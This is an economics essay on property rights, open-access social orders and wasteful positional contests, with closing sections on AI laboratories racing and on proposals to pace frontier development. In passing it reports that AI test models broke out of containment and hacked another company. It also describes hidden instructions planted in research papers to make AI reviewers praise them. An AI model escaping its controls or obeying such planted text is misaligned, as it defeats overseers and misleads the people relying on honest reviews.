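Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, had already modelled judges who had no police. Their setting was the fairs of Champagne in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where merchants from all over Europe met and most pairs of traders seldom met twice. In the model, a merchant pays a judge a small fee before a deal to learn whether the other party has ignored an earlier judgment. If he is cheated after asking, he can bring a case and the judge can award damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but merchants who check the record will refuse to trade honestly with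 him until he does. Because only those who asked may sue, every merchant has a reason to check. The model fits the history poorly, however. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs' rise and decline depended on those authorities' policies. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers doubt whether the merchants' law ever existed as a legal code. The model shows that such a system could work, but gives no example of one that worked without a ruler's support.

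### What secure property is worth

England's revolution was a single case, and too much else changed around it to measure the effect of safer property. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson studied former colonies instead. They argue that Europeans settled in large numbers where they survived, as in New Zealand, and demanded institutions that protected their property. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, as in much of West Africa, they set up small posts to extract wealth. These institutions tended to outlast colonial rule, so the death rates of nineteenth-century soldiers should help to predict how safe property is now. If those death rates affect today's incomes only through institutions, economists can use them to separate the effect of institutions on income from the effect of income on institutions.

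"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" uses death rates for 64 former colonies. In the United States, about 15 soldiers in every 1,000 died each year. In Nigeria the figure was about 2,000, which is possible because troops sent to replace the dead also died. The paper measures the security of property by a consulting firm's ratings of the risk that a government would seize an investment, from 0 to 10, with higher ratings meaning lower risk. The estimates implied that raising a country's rating from Nigeria's 5.6 to Chile's 7.8 would make it about seven times as rich in the long run. Chile was about eleven times as rich as Nigeria.

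The economist David Albouy published a critique of the death rates in 2012. Acemoglu and his colleagues had assigned 36 of the 64 countries a rate from another country, often on weak grounds. Some rates described soldiers in barracks and others soldiers on campaign, who died much faster, and the campaign rates were used more often for countries that are poor today. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and the ratings became too weak to support the estimate. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that he had dropped more than half of their sample, and that their results held if they capped the highest death rates.

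The other objection is that settlers brought schooling and skills as well as laws, so the old death rates may affect incomes through both. This is harder to settle with better data. The three economists won the Nobel prize in 2024, and few of their colleagues doubt that institutions matter for income, but the sevenfold figure deserves much less confidence.

In *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), Acemoglu and Johnson compared protection against rulers and other powerful people with courts that enforce private contracts. They measured protection by the limits on the head of government's power, and contract enforcement by the number of formal steps needed to recover money through a court, such as the amount of a bounced cheque. Former British colonies inherited simpler court procedures, which helped Acemoglu and Johnson separate the effects of the two. Countries that limited their rulers had much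 higher incomes and more investment. Countries with cumbersome courts were not clearly poorer, although they relied less on stock markets.

They suggested that people can work round a slow court by demanding cash in advance, charging more interest or dealing with relatives, but cannot work round a government that takes their property. This is plausible, though the study relies on the disputed death rates. Working round a court also has drawbacks. Johannes Boehm and Ezra Oberfield (2020) found that in Indian states with badly congested courts, factories that needed custom-made parts bought less from other firms and did more of the work themselves, which is wasteful if another firm would do it better.

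### Fences and boundary stones

Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems. Settlers on the American Plains in the 1870s could get legal title to a farm, but cattle wandered in and ate the crops, and farmers often had no claim to damages unless they had fenced their fields. Fences were expensive even where there was wood. According to an official survey of 1871, the country's fences were worth about as much as all its livestock. On the Plains, a wooden fence could cost more than the land inside it.

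Barbed wire, patented in its successful form in 1874, needed very little wood and became cheap and common after 1880. Richard Hornbeck's *Barbed Wire* (2010) compares counties with almost no trees, where the wire should have helped farmers most, with counties that were about 6 percent woodland. From 1880 to 1890, crop productivity rose about 23 percent more in the treeless counties. Farmers there also improved more of their land and moved towards the crops that cattle damaged most. Railways or good rain would not obviously have favoured vulnerable crops over hay in treeless counties, so protection is the most likely explanation. As with the watchmen in Migori, a land title was worth much more once crops were physically protected from the neighbours.

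Benin's government used lotteries to choose which villages would get help mapping their land. Surveyors walked the boundaries with the owners and neighbours and marked the corners with stones. For *Formalization without Certification?* (2018), Markus Goldstein and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 households in nearly 300 villages soon after the mapping, mostly before official certificates had arrived. Households in the chosen villages made between 23 and 43 percent more long-term investments, such as planting trees and perennial crops, depending on the measure. Oil palms take years to produce a first harvest, so a person who plants one needs to expect to keep the land until then.

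Women in the chosen villages also left more of their land fallow, which restores the soil but can make a plot look abandoned to someone who wants it. They shifted work to unsurveyed plots outside the village, apparently to guard them. The survey came too early to show whether incomes would rise, but it is strong evidence that people invest more when others agree on where their land ends.

### Growth without secure property

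North and Weingast called a government's ability to commit to private rights "an essential condition for growth". China is the hardest case for this claim, because its output per head grew by about 8 percent a year for three decades after 1978, while the Communist Party controlled the courts and no parliament could refuse it money. The constitution did not recognize private firms until 1988 or protect private property in general until 2004, and farmers still do not own their land.

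Property in rural China became much more secure after 1978, though from a very low level. Under the communes, a farmer who worked harder shared the extra grain with everybody. After 1978, households farmed their own plots, owed the state a quota and kept or sold the rest. They had no title to the land, but they could reasonably expect to keep any output above the quota. Justin Yifu Lin (1992) estimated that the switch to household farming produced about half of the growth in farm output up to 1984.

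China's industrial growth is harder to explain, because townships and villages owned many of the new firms. These firms employed about 28 million people in 1978 and 135 million by 1996. Many private owners also registered their firms as collective property, a practice known as wearing a red hat. Jiahua Che and Yingyi Qian (1998) argued that local government ownership protected firms better than private ownership would have. Local governments could keep much of the revenue from their firms and spent part of it on roads and schools. The central government wanted these anyway, so it had less reason to take the money. Local officials also competed for investors, who could move to the next province, and could hope for promotion if the local economy grew. Like Olson's settled bandit, they gained from the growth of the economy they taxed.

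These arrangements gave many investors security without independent courts, so the strong form of North and Weingast's claim is false. A weaker form still holds, that people invest when they expect to keep the proceeds and that courts are one source of that expectation. But protection that rests on an official's interests can weaken when those interests change, and it favours firms with connections.

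Recent years have tested how secure private property is in China. In 2021 the government banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects within weeks, which destroyed much of a large industry. Local governments' income from selling land rights then fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Chinese media began to use the phrase "deep-sea fishing" for police trips to richer provinces to freeze or seize private firms' money. England's Stuart kings had also turned on merchants when royal income from land ran out. Private investment shrank slightly in 2023 and again in 2024, though the housing collapse probably explains most of this.

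In May 2025 a Chinese law to promote the private economy came into force, with provisions against the abuse of police powers for profit, but the courts that apply it still answer to the Communist Party.

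## From privileged elites to open access

In China, a firm's property is safer if its owner knows the right officials. Most people in the past ten thousand years have lived with some version of this arrangement, according to *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009). North, Wallis and Weingast conclude that most societies stop their powerful members from fighting by giving them privileges that a war would destroy. At the time, perhaps 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's population, kept the peace in another way.

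North, Wallis and Weingast started from a disagreement with Mancur Olson. Olson's stationary bandit rules alone, but a real ruler needs generals, governors and tax collectors, any of whom might take his men over to a rival. In an earlier paper, *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006), they called the single-ruler picture "inherently flawed" and treated the state as an agreement among people who could each do the others great harm.

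### Privilege as the price of peace

Suppose two neighbouring lords each have their own armed men and collect 100 a year from their villages in peacetime (the numbers are invented). A war would burn fields and drive farmers away, cutting each territory's yield to 40, so even a lord who won and took both would collect only 80 that year. Each lord is better off leaving the other alone, and knows that the other is too. They keep their weapons because a lord who disarmed would be helpless if his neighbour attacked.

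A winner could expect 200 a year once the fields recovered, but North and colleagues argue that this is not reason enough to fight, because another armed man always turns up and the winner would soon have to fight or share again. If a ruler could be sure that no rival would appear, he would do better to conquer everyone, and Olson's model would describe him well.

The lords can grow richer by bringing in people who don't fight. They might give one merchant the sole right to trade across the border, which earns him a rent and gives him a reason to want peace. Bishops, judges and governors also receive privileges. This is a limited-access order, a society that keeps the peace by reserving valuable positions, and their rents, for people able to use violence and for their allies.

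The privileges keep the peace only while they are scarce. Suppose a general's exclusive licence to import salt earns him a rent of 50 a year. If he rebelled, he could expect to plunder 30 a year, but no ships would call during a civil war and his licence would be worthless, so he stays loyal. Then the king lets anybody import salt. Salt gets cheaper for every household, but the general's rent drops to 5, so he would now gain more by rebelling. The king could offer him a pension to make up for the lost rent, but a poor government may not collect enough tax to pay for one.

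The size of the ruling coalition is a problem for the same reason. Admitting another warlord removes a threat but divides the rents among more members. If the shares become too small, members do better by fighting.

A limited-access order, such as the Roman Empire, can produce far more than a society at war with itself. But it has to stop many people from producing. In the 1980s the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto sent researchers to legally register a small garment workshop in Lima, and it took them 289 days. People without privileges also invest less, because the government doesn't need their support and so has little reason to keep its promises to them. Politics distorts prices too, as when a politician who controls the water supply sells it below cost to districts that vote for him. North and colleagues argue that a society whose elites charged the monopoly price would be far more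 productive than one that allocates goods by political loyalty.

Incomes in these societies differed by a factor of 20 when North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) compared them in *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*. The paper sorts the societies by the organizations they can sustain. In a fragile order, such as Somalia, the state barely holds together. In a basic order, such as Cuba, the state is stable but every lasting organization is tied to it. A mature order, such as Mexico, has many private organizations, though they need the state's approval.

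### When reform restarts the fighting

North and colleagues warned that freer markets can bring violence back by removing the rents that restrain powerful people. Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa trade illustrates the danger. After independence in 1960, a state board fixed the price farmers received, usually well below the world price, and favoured exporters got quotas. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny used the money this system raised, along with government posts, to satisfy leaders from every region, including the poorer north. The country went almost forty years without a civil war or a successful coup.

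Foreign lenders, led by the World Bank, pressed the government to free the trade, because the board taxed farmers heavily and fed corruption. The government abolished the board in 1999. That December, soldiers mutinied over pay and overthrew Houphouët-Boigny's successor, Henri Konan Bédié. In 2002 rebels seized the north, and the country stayed divided for years.

The reform was probably not the main cause. Cocoa prices collapsed in the late 1980s, so the rents had shrunk long before the board disappeared. Bédié had also promoted a narrow idea of who was truly Ivorian, which helped keep a northern rival, Alassane Ouattara, out of presidential elections. The case is therefore better evidence that peace depended on sharing the rents than that free entry destroyed it.

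North and colleagues advise violent countries to build a stable limited-access order first and leave democracy and open markets for later. This may save lives, but it would also suit a corrupt ruler who wants to delay those reforms.

### How competition protects itself

In an open-access order, any citizen may form a firm, a party or an association under the same impersonal rules, and the courts enforce the contracts these organizations make. Only the state may use force, and clear rules limit when it can, so everyone else has to compete through prices, products or votes.

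Suppose a minister wants to give a friend the only licence to run buses. In a limited-access order, the people who would lose have no organization, or they owe their privileges to the same minister. In an open-access order, rival bus companies already have lawyers and a trade association, and the opposition party is looking for an issue to campaign on. The minister can't easily cut off that party's funding, because its donors earn their money in businesses he doesn't control.

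Open markets give political parties independent supporters, and competition between parties helps keep the markets open. North and colleagues call this mutual support the double balance. Rents still exist, but a company that makes a better bus earns high profits only until others copy it. A government that hands out too many privileges loses tax revenue as the economy shrinks and investors leave.

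Olson expected the spread of interest groups to harm a country, but North and colleagues think the groups block one another, though this doesn't always happen. American sugar growers have been protected from foreign competition for most of the time since 1934. Confectionery makers pay higher prices as a result and have their own lobby, but they have repeatedly failed to end the protection.

A country's laws don't show which kind of order it has. Mexico held regular elections for decades while one party always won the presidency. Many voters preferred the opposition but feared their town would lose basic services if they voted for it. Similarly, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Belin Neyapti found in 1992 that laws making a central bank independent helped explain low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. North and colleagues believe such laws need independent private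 organizations to defend them.

### Three conditions for the passage

Powerful people will not give up their privileges unless they gain from doing so. *The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) describes how this can happen in two steps. Elites first turn their personal privileges into rights that don't depend on who holds them, and then extend those rights to other people. Three conditions make this possible.

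The first condition is the rule of law for elites. England lacked it in 1469, when the duke of Norfolk besieged Caister Castle with a small army and took it from the Paston family, who had inherited it under a disputed will. The Pastons got the castle back only after he died seven years later. When a society meets this condition, a duke who wants his neighbour's castle has to go to court, and the judges treat all elites of the same legal standing alike.

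Organizations also have to outlive their members. The Roman emperor Tiberius left a will making his grandson Gemellus joint heir with Caligula, but Caligula had the will annulled and Gemellus killed. The empire lasted for centuries, but no emperor could bind his successor. Medieval kings often ignored their predecessors' debts for the same reason. A partnership has a similar weakness because it ends when a partner dies. A corporation continues after its members die, but it can rely on the courts for a hundred years only if the state keeps its own promises for that long. Parliament's backing of the English debt after 1688 was a step toward such a state.

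The third condition is political control of the military. When several lords have armies, every merchant needs a protector in case war breaks out, and a contract between two lords' clients is risky. Uniting the armies removes this risk, but whoever commands them could rob everybody else. From 1689 the English Parliament authorized military discipline only for short periods, usually a year, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would soon lose his legal power to punish deserters. North and colleagues consider this the hardest condition to meet, and think that neither Britain nor France met it until the eighteenth century.

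Meeting the conditions does not guarantee further progress. North and colleagues suggest that classical Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy all came close to open access without reaching it.

### Extending the rules to everyone

Early trading companies were monopolies owned by aristocrats and rich merchants. An owner who wanted to sell his shares needed buyers, and a buyer would pay the full price only if the courts protected him as well as they protected a duke. The elite therefore gained when courts treated all shareholders alike, and also gained when wealthy outsiders could buy shares.

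Some governments opened access by accident. In the 1810s Massachusetts taxed bank capital to keep new banks out. The state owned shares in some existing banks, but it found that the tax brought in more than its dividends, so it sold the shares and let new banks open freely. By the early 1830s the tax supplied over half of the state's revenue, and Massachusetts had more banks than any other state.

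Elsewhere in the United States, a company usually needed its own act of the legislature, which politicians could trade for support. By the 1830s most states let nearly all white men vote. The Democrats under Andrew Jackson built a national party with local committees and conventions, and their opponents, the Whigs, copied them. Turnout among eligible voters rose from about 27 percent in the presidential election of 1824 to about 80 percent in 1840.

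A depression followed, and in 1841 and 1842 several states defaulted on debts they had taken on for canals, railways and banks. Voters were angry about the privileges behind these projects, so northern states passed general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met standard requirements form a company. New York put the principle into its constitution in 1846. Britain let companies form by simple registration in 1844, and its parties built mass organizations after a reform of 1867 gave many working men the vote.

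General incorporation was a small legal change, because corporations already existed and lawyers knew how they worked. But it ended a large source of rent, because politicians could no longer sell favours to founders who wanted to incorporate.

### Did it start earlier?

North and colleagues assume that armed men want to join the ruling coalition. *Understanding the economics of limited access orders* (van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw, 2016) questions this with a formal model in which each armed man chooses between joining the coalition and working alone as a warlord. Coalition members tax like Olson's settled bandits, and warlords plunder like his roving ones.

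If land becomes more productive, the coalition lowers its tax rate to encourage farmers. But bigger harvests also give warlords more to steal, so some members leave to become warlords. A society therefore tends to have either heavy taxes or many warlords, and better farming alone does not solve the problem. The best solution is for members to cooperate more closely, so that a small coalition can control most of the land and still tax lightly.

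Van Bavel and colleagues also dispute who created the organizations that mattered. From the eleventh century, western European craftsmen, merchants and farmers founded thousands of guilds, towns and village communities, often without a ruler's help. Many bargained over taxes or organized boycotts to keep part of their output away from armed men. From the thirteenth century, towns in the Low Countries and Italy sold perpetual annuities, which buyers would hardly have accepted from an organization they did not expect to last. North and colleagues' main example of a town is eighteenth-century Lille, long after the heyday of independent towns.

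In the model, armed men at first gain from such organizations, because producers who feel safer produce more. They lose only when too much output is out of their reach. This may explain why lords tolerated towns for so long, although the model covers a single isolated society in which all armed men are identical. Guilds also excluded outsiders from their trades, so they both protected producers and collected rents. The evidence moves the origins of lasting organizations back by several centuries, but it doesn't show that access was open to everyone.

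In *Social orders* (2010), the political scientist Norman Schofield offers a different explanation for why access stays limited. He argues that limited-access societies suffer from population pressure on scarce land, which favours risk-taking autocrats who block any move towards democracy. On this view, changing the elite's rules would achieve little until the pressure on land eased.

### Open to whom?

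The Democrats who opened politics to ordinary white men also passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which led to the expulsion of tens of thousands of Native Americans from their land. Many of the party's leaders owned slaves. Britain opened company formation to its own people while it ruled India by force. France seized much of West Africa while it was a republic where all men could vote.

North and colleagues' argument can explain this, because open access protects people who can organize, sue and vote, and gives little protection to anyone else. Predation can therefore decline among citizens while they prey on others. The 2007 paper notes that some commentators see the division of the world into colonies and spheres of influence as a limited-access order, in which the powers kept the peace by sharing out territory.

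Open societies can also help other societies stay closed. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea can sell oil abroad and bank the profits in America or Europe, where property is safe. So they have little need for good courts at home, and the lack of good courts keeps local competitors away.

### Measuring access

The book contains no formal model or statistical test, and North and colleagues offered its history as illustration rather than proof. This makes it hard to say what would prove them wrong. Their 2007 paper counts all low- and middle-income countries as limited-access orders. If income helps to decide which countries are open, the finding that open countries are rich is not evidence for their theory.

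Their rule of thumb about citizenship has a similar problem. They suggested that a society probably has limited access if 5 percent of its people have full rights as citizens, and open access if a third do. Yet they date Britain's transition to open access to about 1850, when fewer than 5 percent of Britons could vote in a parliamentary election.

In an early attempt at measurement, *Social Orders and Growth Fragility*, Kishtainy (2011) looked for links between open access and steadier economic growth. In *Measuring open access orders*, the economist Ryan Murphy (2023) takes the harmonic mean of existing scores for economic freedom, liberal democracy and state capacity, so a single weak score lowers the result sharply. A country that gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. By this measure, 35 of 161 countries were open in 2020, and Switzerland scored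 highest.

The index gives researchers a public standard to argue about, but it is built on the assumption that economic and political openness belong together. Testing the double balance requires measuring the two separately. *Varieties of Limited Access Orders* does this for seven post-Soviet states and finds that their elites combine different degrees of political and economic access and still stay in power.

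The economist Arnold Kling argues in *North, Weingast, and Wallis* that the American order is robust despite authoritarian tendencies on both left and right, because nobody is about to ban whole classes of people from competing. History gives some support to this. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in 2000 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

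Germany's democracy collapsed in 1933, but North and colleagues don't count this as the failure of an open-access order, because they place Germany in 1913 just short of the transition to open access. That is defensible, but a theory is harder to refute when its supporters can decide afterwards that a country never qualified.

Hungary is a more recent warning. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitution and the electoral rules, and businessmen close to him won many public contracts. Opposition parties and private firms remained legal, so the government did not need the kind of ban Kling has in mind. European Union money paid for many of the contracts, so the government could reward its friends without depending entirely on taxes from a healthy economy, which is one of the usual checks.

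## Contests that waste effort even under secure property

Open access sustains competition by letting anybody enter, which helps passengers when a newcomer runs a better bus. But when rewards depend on rank, a newcomer's effort mostly cancels out somebody else's. If a hundred applicants each spend a weekend polishing a letter for one job, the firm still hires only one person. Even a perfect court would have nothing to punish, because none of them steals or cheats.

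The economist Fred Hirsch called such rewards positional in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A spectator who stands on tiptoe sees the parade better, but if the whole crowd does it, no one sees better and the effort is wasted. Hirsch thought education worked partly like this. A degree helps a graduate get a good job by putting her ahead of people without a degree, so when degrees become common, employers ask for a higher one.

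The economist Robert Frank often illustrates positional competition with an example from Thomas Schelling. Hockey players once went without helmets because a bare head made it slightly easier to see and hear. When all of them did so, none had an advantage and all risked a fractured skull, so many would have welcomed a rule requiring helmets.

### How much a contest burns

Gordon Tullock, who had worked out the social cost of theft, published the standard model of such contests in 1980. A rival's chance of winning equals his share of everything the rivals spend. If the prize is worth *V*, he spends *x* and the total is *X*, he can expect to gain

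*V* · *x*/*X* − *x*.

He goes on spending until one more unit raises his chance of winning by just enough to pay for itself, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. If there are *n* equal rivals, *X* is *nx*, and each of them spends

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Economists call the share of the prize that the rivals use up dissipation. For a prize of 100, the formula gives these figures:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each can expect to gain |
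|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals who agreed to spend only 1 each would still have even chances, and each could expect to gain 49 instead of 25. But if one broke the agreement and spent 9, he would win nine times out of ten and could expect to gain 81.

As the number of contestants grows, dissipation approaches 100 percent, the same result that free entry produced among Cowen and Tabarrok's burglars. Open entry erodes rents in the bus business, but in these contests it adds to the waste. The waste also depends on the decisiveness of effort, which Hirshleifer used to explain when anarchy lasts. If decisiveness is one half, so that extra effort improves a rival's chances less, two rivals waste 25 between them. If it is 2, they waste the whole 100.

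Some of this spending may benefit other people. Suppose two drug companies each spend 25 racing for a patent worth 100. The loser's trials show other researchers which compounds fail, and patients get the drug sooner. If those benefits are worth 60 to people outside the race, they exceed the 50 the companies spent. If the two companies spend the same 50 lobbying for the sole right to sell an old drug, outsiders gain nothing and will probably pay more for the drug.

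### Racing for microseconds

Stock exchanges record the time of every message they receive, so economists can measure races between traders unusually well. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares trades in New York, and futures on the same index trade in Chicago. When the futures price jumps, every fast trading firm can see that offers to sell the fund at the old price are too cheap. Firms that posted those offers try to cancel them before rivals can buy.

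*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blamed this race on how exchanges work. An exchange handles orders continuously and one at a time. Even if five firms with identical equipment see the news at the same instant, one message still comes first, and its sender makes a profit. The firm with the outdated offer would cancel it in time only one time in five. It makes up for its losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

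The race to trade faster takes up real resources. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York, at a cost of about $300 million. It cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster. Trading firms also rent space next to exchanges and on the exchanges' roofs, and they hire able engineers who could be doing other work. Murphy and colleagues feared that rent-seeking would divert talent in a similar way.

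This spending did not reduce the profits firms were competing for. Budish and colleagues found that price gaps between the futures and the fund typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but were about as profitable as before, so firms had to be faster each year to make the same money. Slides for a talk, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, describe these profits as looking like a constant.

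Budish and colleagues valued that one trade at about $75 million a year, which left open how much such races cost the market as a whole. Ordinary market data show the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include those attempts, for its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015. The sample held 2.2 billion messages, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

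Trading firms raced to trade each of the 100 largest companies' shares an average of 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's, and the winner won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the wins and 87 percent of the losses.

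An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the global figure from a few weeks of trading on one exchange, and it measures the prize rather than what firms spend to win it. In Tullock's model, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of the prize, but these six firms are not equal, so that fraction may not apply to them.

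### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Being 5 microseconds faster would then help only if the news broke in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, a 1 in 20,000 chance. Firms trying to buy at an outdated offer would also arrive in the same batch and have to outbid one another. If the offer stood at 100.00 and the fund was now worth 100.05, they would push the price up to about 100.05, and the seller would lose nothing. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batches would allow larger trades at each price and would probably make sudden, brief crashes less likely.

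There is little direct evidence on frequent batches. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches, eventually every five seconds, but switched to continuous trading in 2020. Some European exchanges run short auctions alongside continuous trading, where the race for speed continues. The best evidence that speed harms investors is a 2020 study by Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov, which found that when rain disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York, the fastest traders lost their advantage and trading became cheaper.

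Other exchanges tried a speed bump, a short deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which takes 350 microseconds. A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, delayed most orders that accepted a posted price but let many of the firms posting prices skip the wait. Haoming Chen and colleagues reported in 2017 that this helped those firms and raised trading costs across the Canadian market. A delay can therefore favour a different group of fast traders, depending on who has to wait.

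Exchanges also have a reason to leave the race alone. According to the investment firm a16z crypto, which hosted a talk by Budish, they make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. (Traders also compete over the order of transactions on blockchains, where they can bid for a place in the queue.)

### Letters that cost nothing to write

Contests can also change when competing takes less effort. On the website Freelancer.com, programmers compete for small jobs by sending firms a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models were common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, a large advantage when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

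Those letters took time to write, and able programmers were more willing to spend it, so employers could learn something about a programmer from a good letter. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Among proposals written with it, those that fit the job better tended to have taken less effort. After language models spread, employers gave much less weight to fit, and fit no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

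To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative letters. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Total surplus, the combined gain of workers and employers, fell by 1 percent, even though nobody spent time writing letters. So the old letters were worth a little more than the effort of writing them, although they look like pure waste in Tullock's model. The simulation leaves out other effects of language models, such as making programmers more productive.

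People also send more application letters when each takes less time to write. Suppose 20 people each spend an hour applying for a job, and the employer takes two minutes to read each letter. The total is 20 hours and 40 minutes. If software cuts the writing to a minute and 400 people apply, the applicants spend under 7 hours in total, but the employer needs more than 13 hours to read the letters. The total is still about 20 hours, and the employer learns less.

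These numbers are invented, but applications and submissions have surged in practice. The New York Times reported in 2025 that people were sending about 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45 percent more than a year earlier. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking stories in February 2023, after its editor counted about 500 machine-written submissions in under three weeks.

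Many employers now use software to screen applications, which gives applicants a reason to write for the software. This can lead to attempts to manipulate the software, as has happened in academic publishing. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, telling any AI reviewer to praise them.

### The race between AI laboratories

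Companies that build the most advanced AI models sell things people want, so their rivalry is partly like that of the bus companies, but it is also a contest for position. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. A company that is slightly ahead can also use its model to help build the next one. If companies skimp on safety to keep up, some of the risk falls on people outside the race.

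In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken out and hacked another company, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, because each company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described a version of the hockey players' problem, writing that companies and countries gain by pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if humanity would be better off if the technology arrived more slowly (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*).

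The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause, and they disagreed about whether to use that ability. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in the same week that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

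On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

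Agreeing required little of them. Anthropic did more in November, when it postponed the main training of its next model until January. Smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new model to research the next one's capabilities, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported.

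Amodei also sees some good effects of competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that this draws rivals into the race for speed as well as the race to the top. Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's recruiting, and nobody outside the company has measured which effect is larger.

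### Caps, taxes, new prizes and agreements

A cap on spending is the simplest remedy. If a rule limits each of Tullock's two rivals to 10, together they waste 20 instead of 50, and their chances of winning stay even. But rivals tend to shift their effort to whatever the rule does not cover, and a cap can protect a well-known incumbent from a newcomer who needs to spend more to be noticed.

A tax lets the rivals choose how much to spend. Under a 100 percent tax on contest spending, the two rivals each spend 12.5 on the contest and pay another 12.5 in tax. The total they pay is still 50, but half of it goes to the public. Frank has long argued for a steeply progressive consumption tax because much luxury spending is an attempt to keep ahead of other people. The tax works well only if officials can tell contest spending from useful spending, which would be hard in a laboratory that uses the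 same chips to train a new model and test its safety.

Batch auctions make traders compete on price instead of speed, so nobody has to police spending on faster cables. Some research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, similarly draw lots between proposals that reviewers cannot rank by quality, which gives applicants less reason to spend another month polishing.

Positional races can have useful by-products, as their defenders point out. Electronic trading made investing cheaper, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. Whether a race is wasteful depends on what the latest round of effort adds. In trading it seems to add very little, and the old letters on Freelancer.com added slightly more than they cost. AI laboratories' effort produces the products themselves, so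 limiting it could deprive the public of a great deal as well as prevent harm. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also holds that competition drives progress and gives people choice.

A binding agreement solved the hockey players' problem, but among companies it can look like a cartel. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), charges that Anthropic accepted evaluators and then asked governments to impose them on its competitors, a familiar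 way of raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could easily afford to comply.

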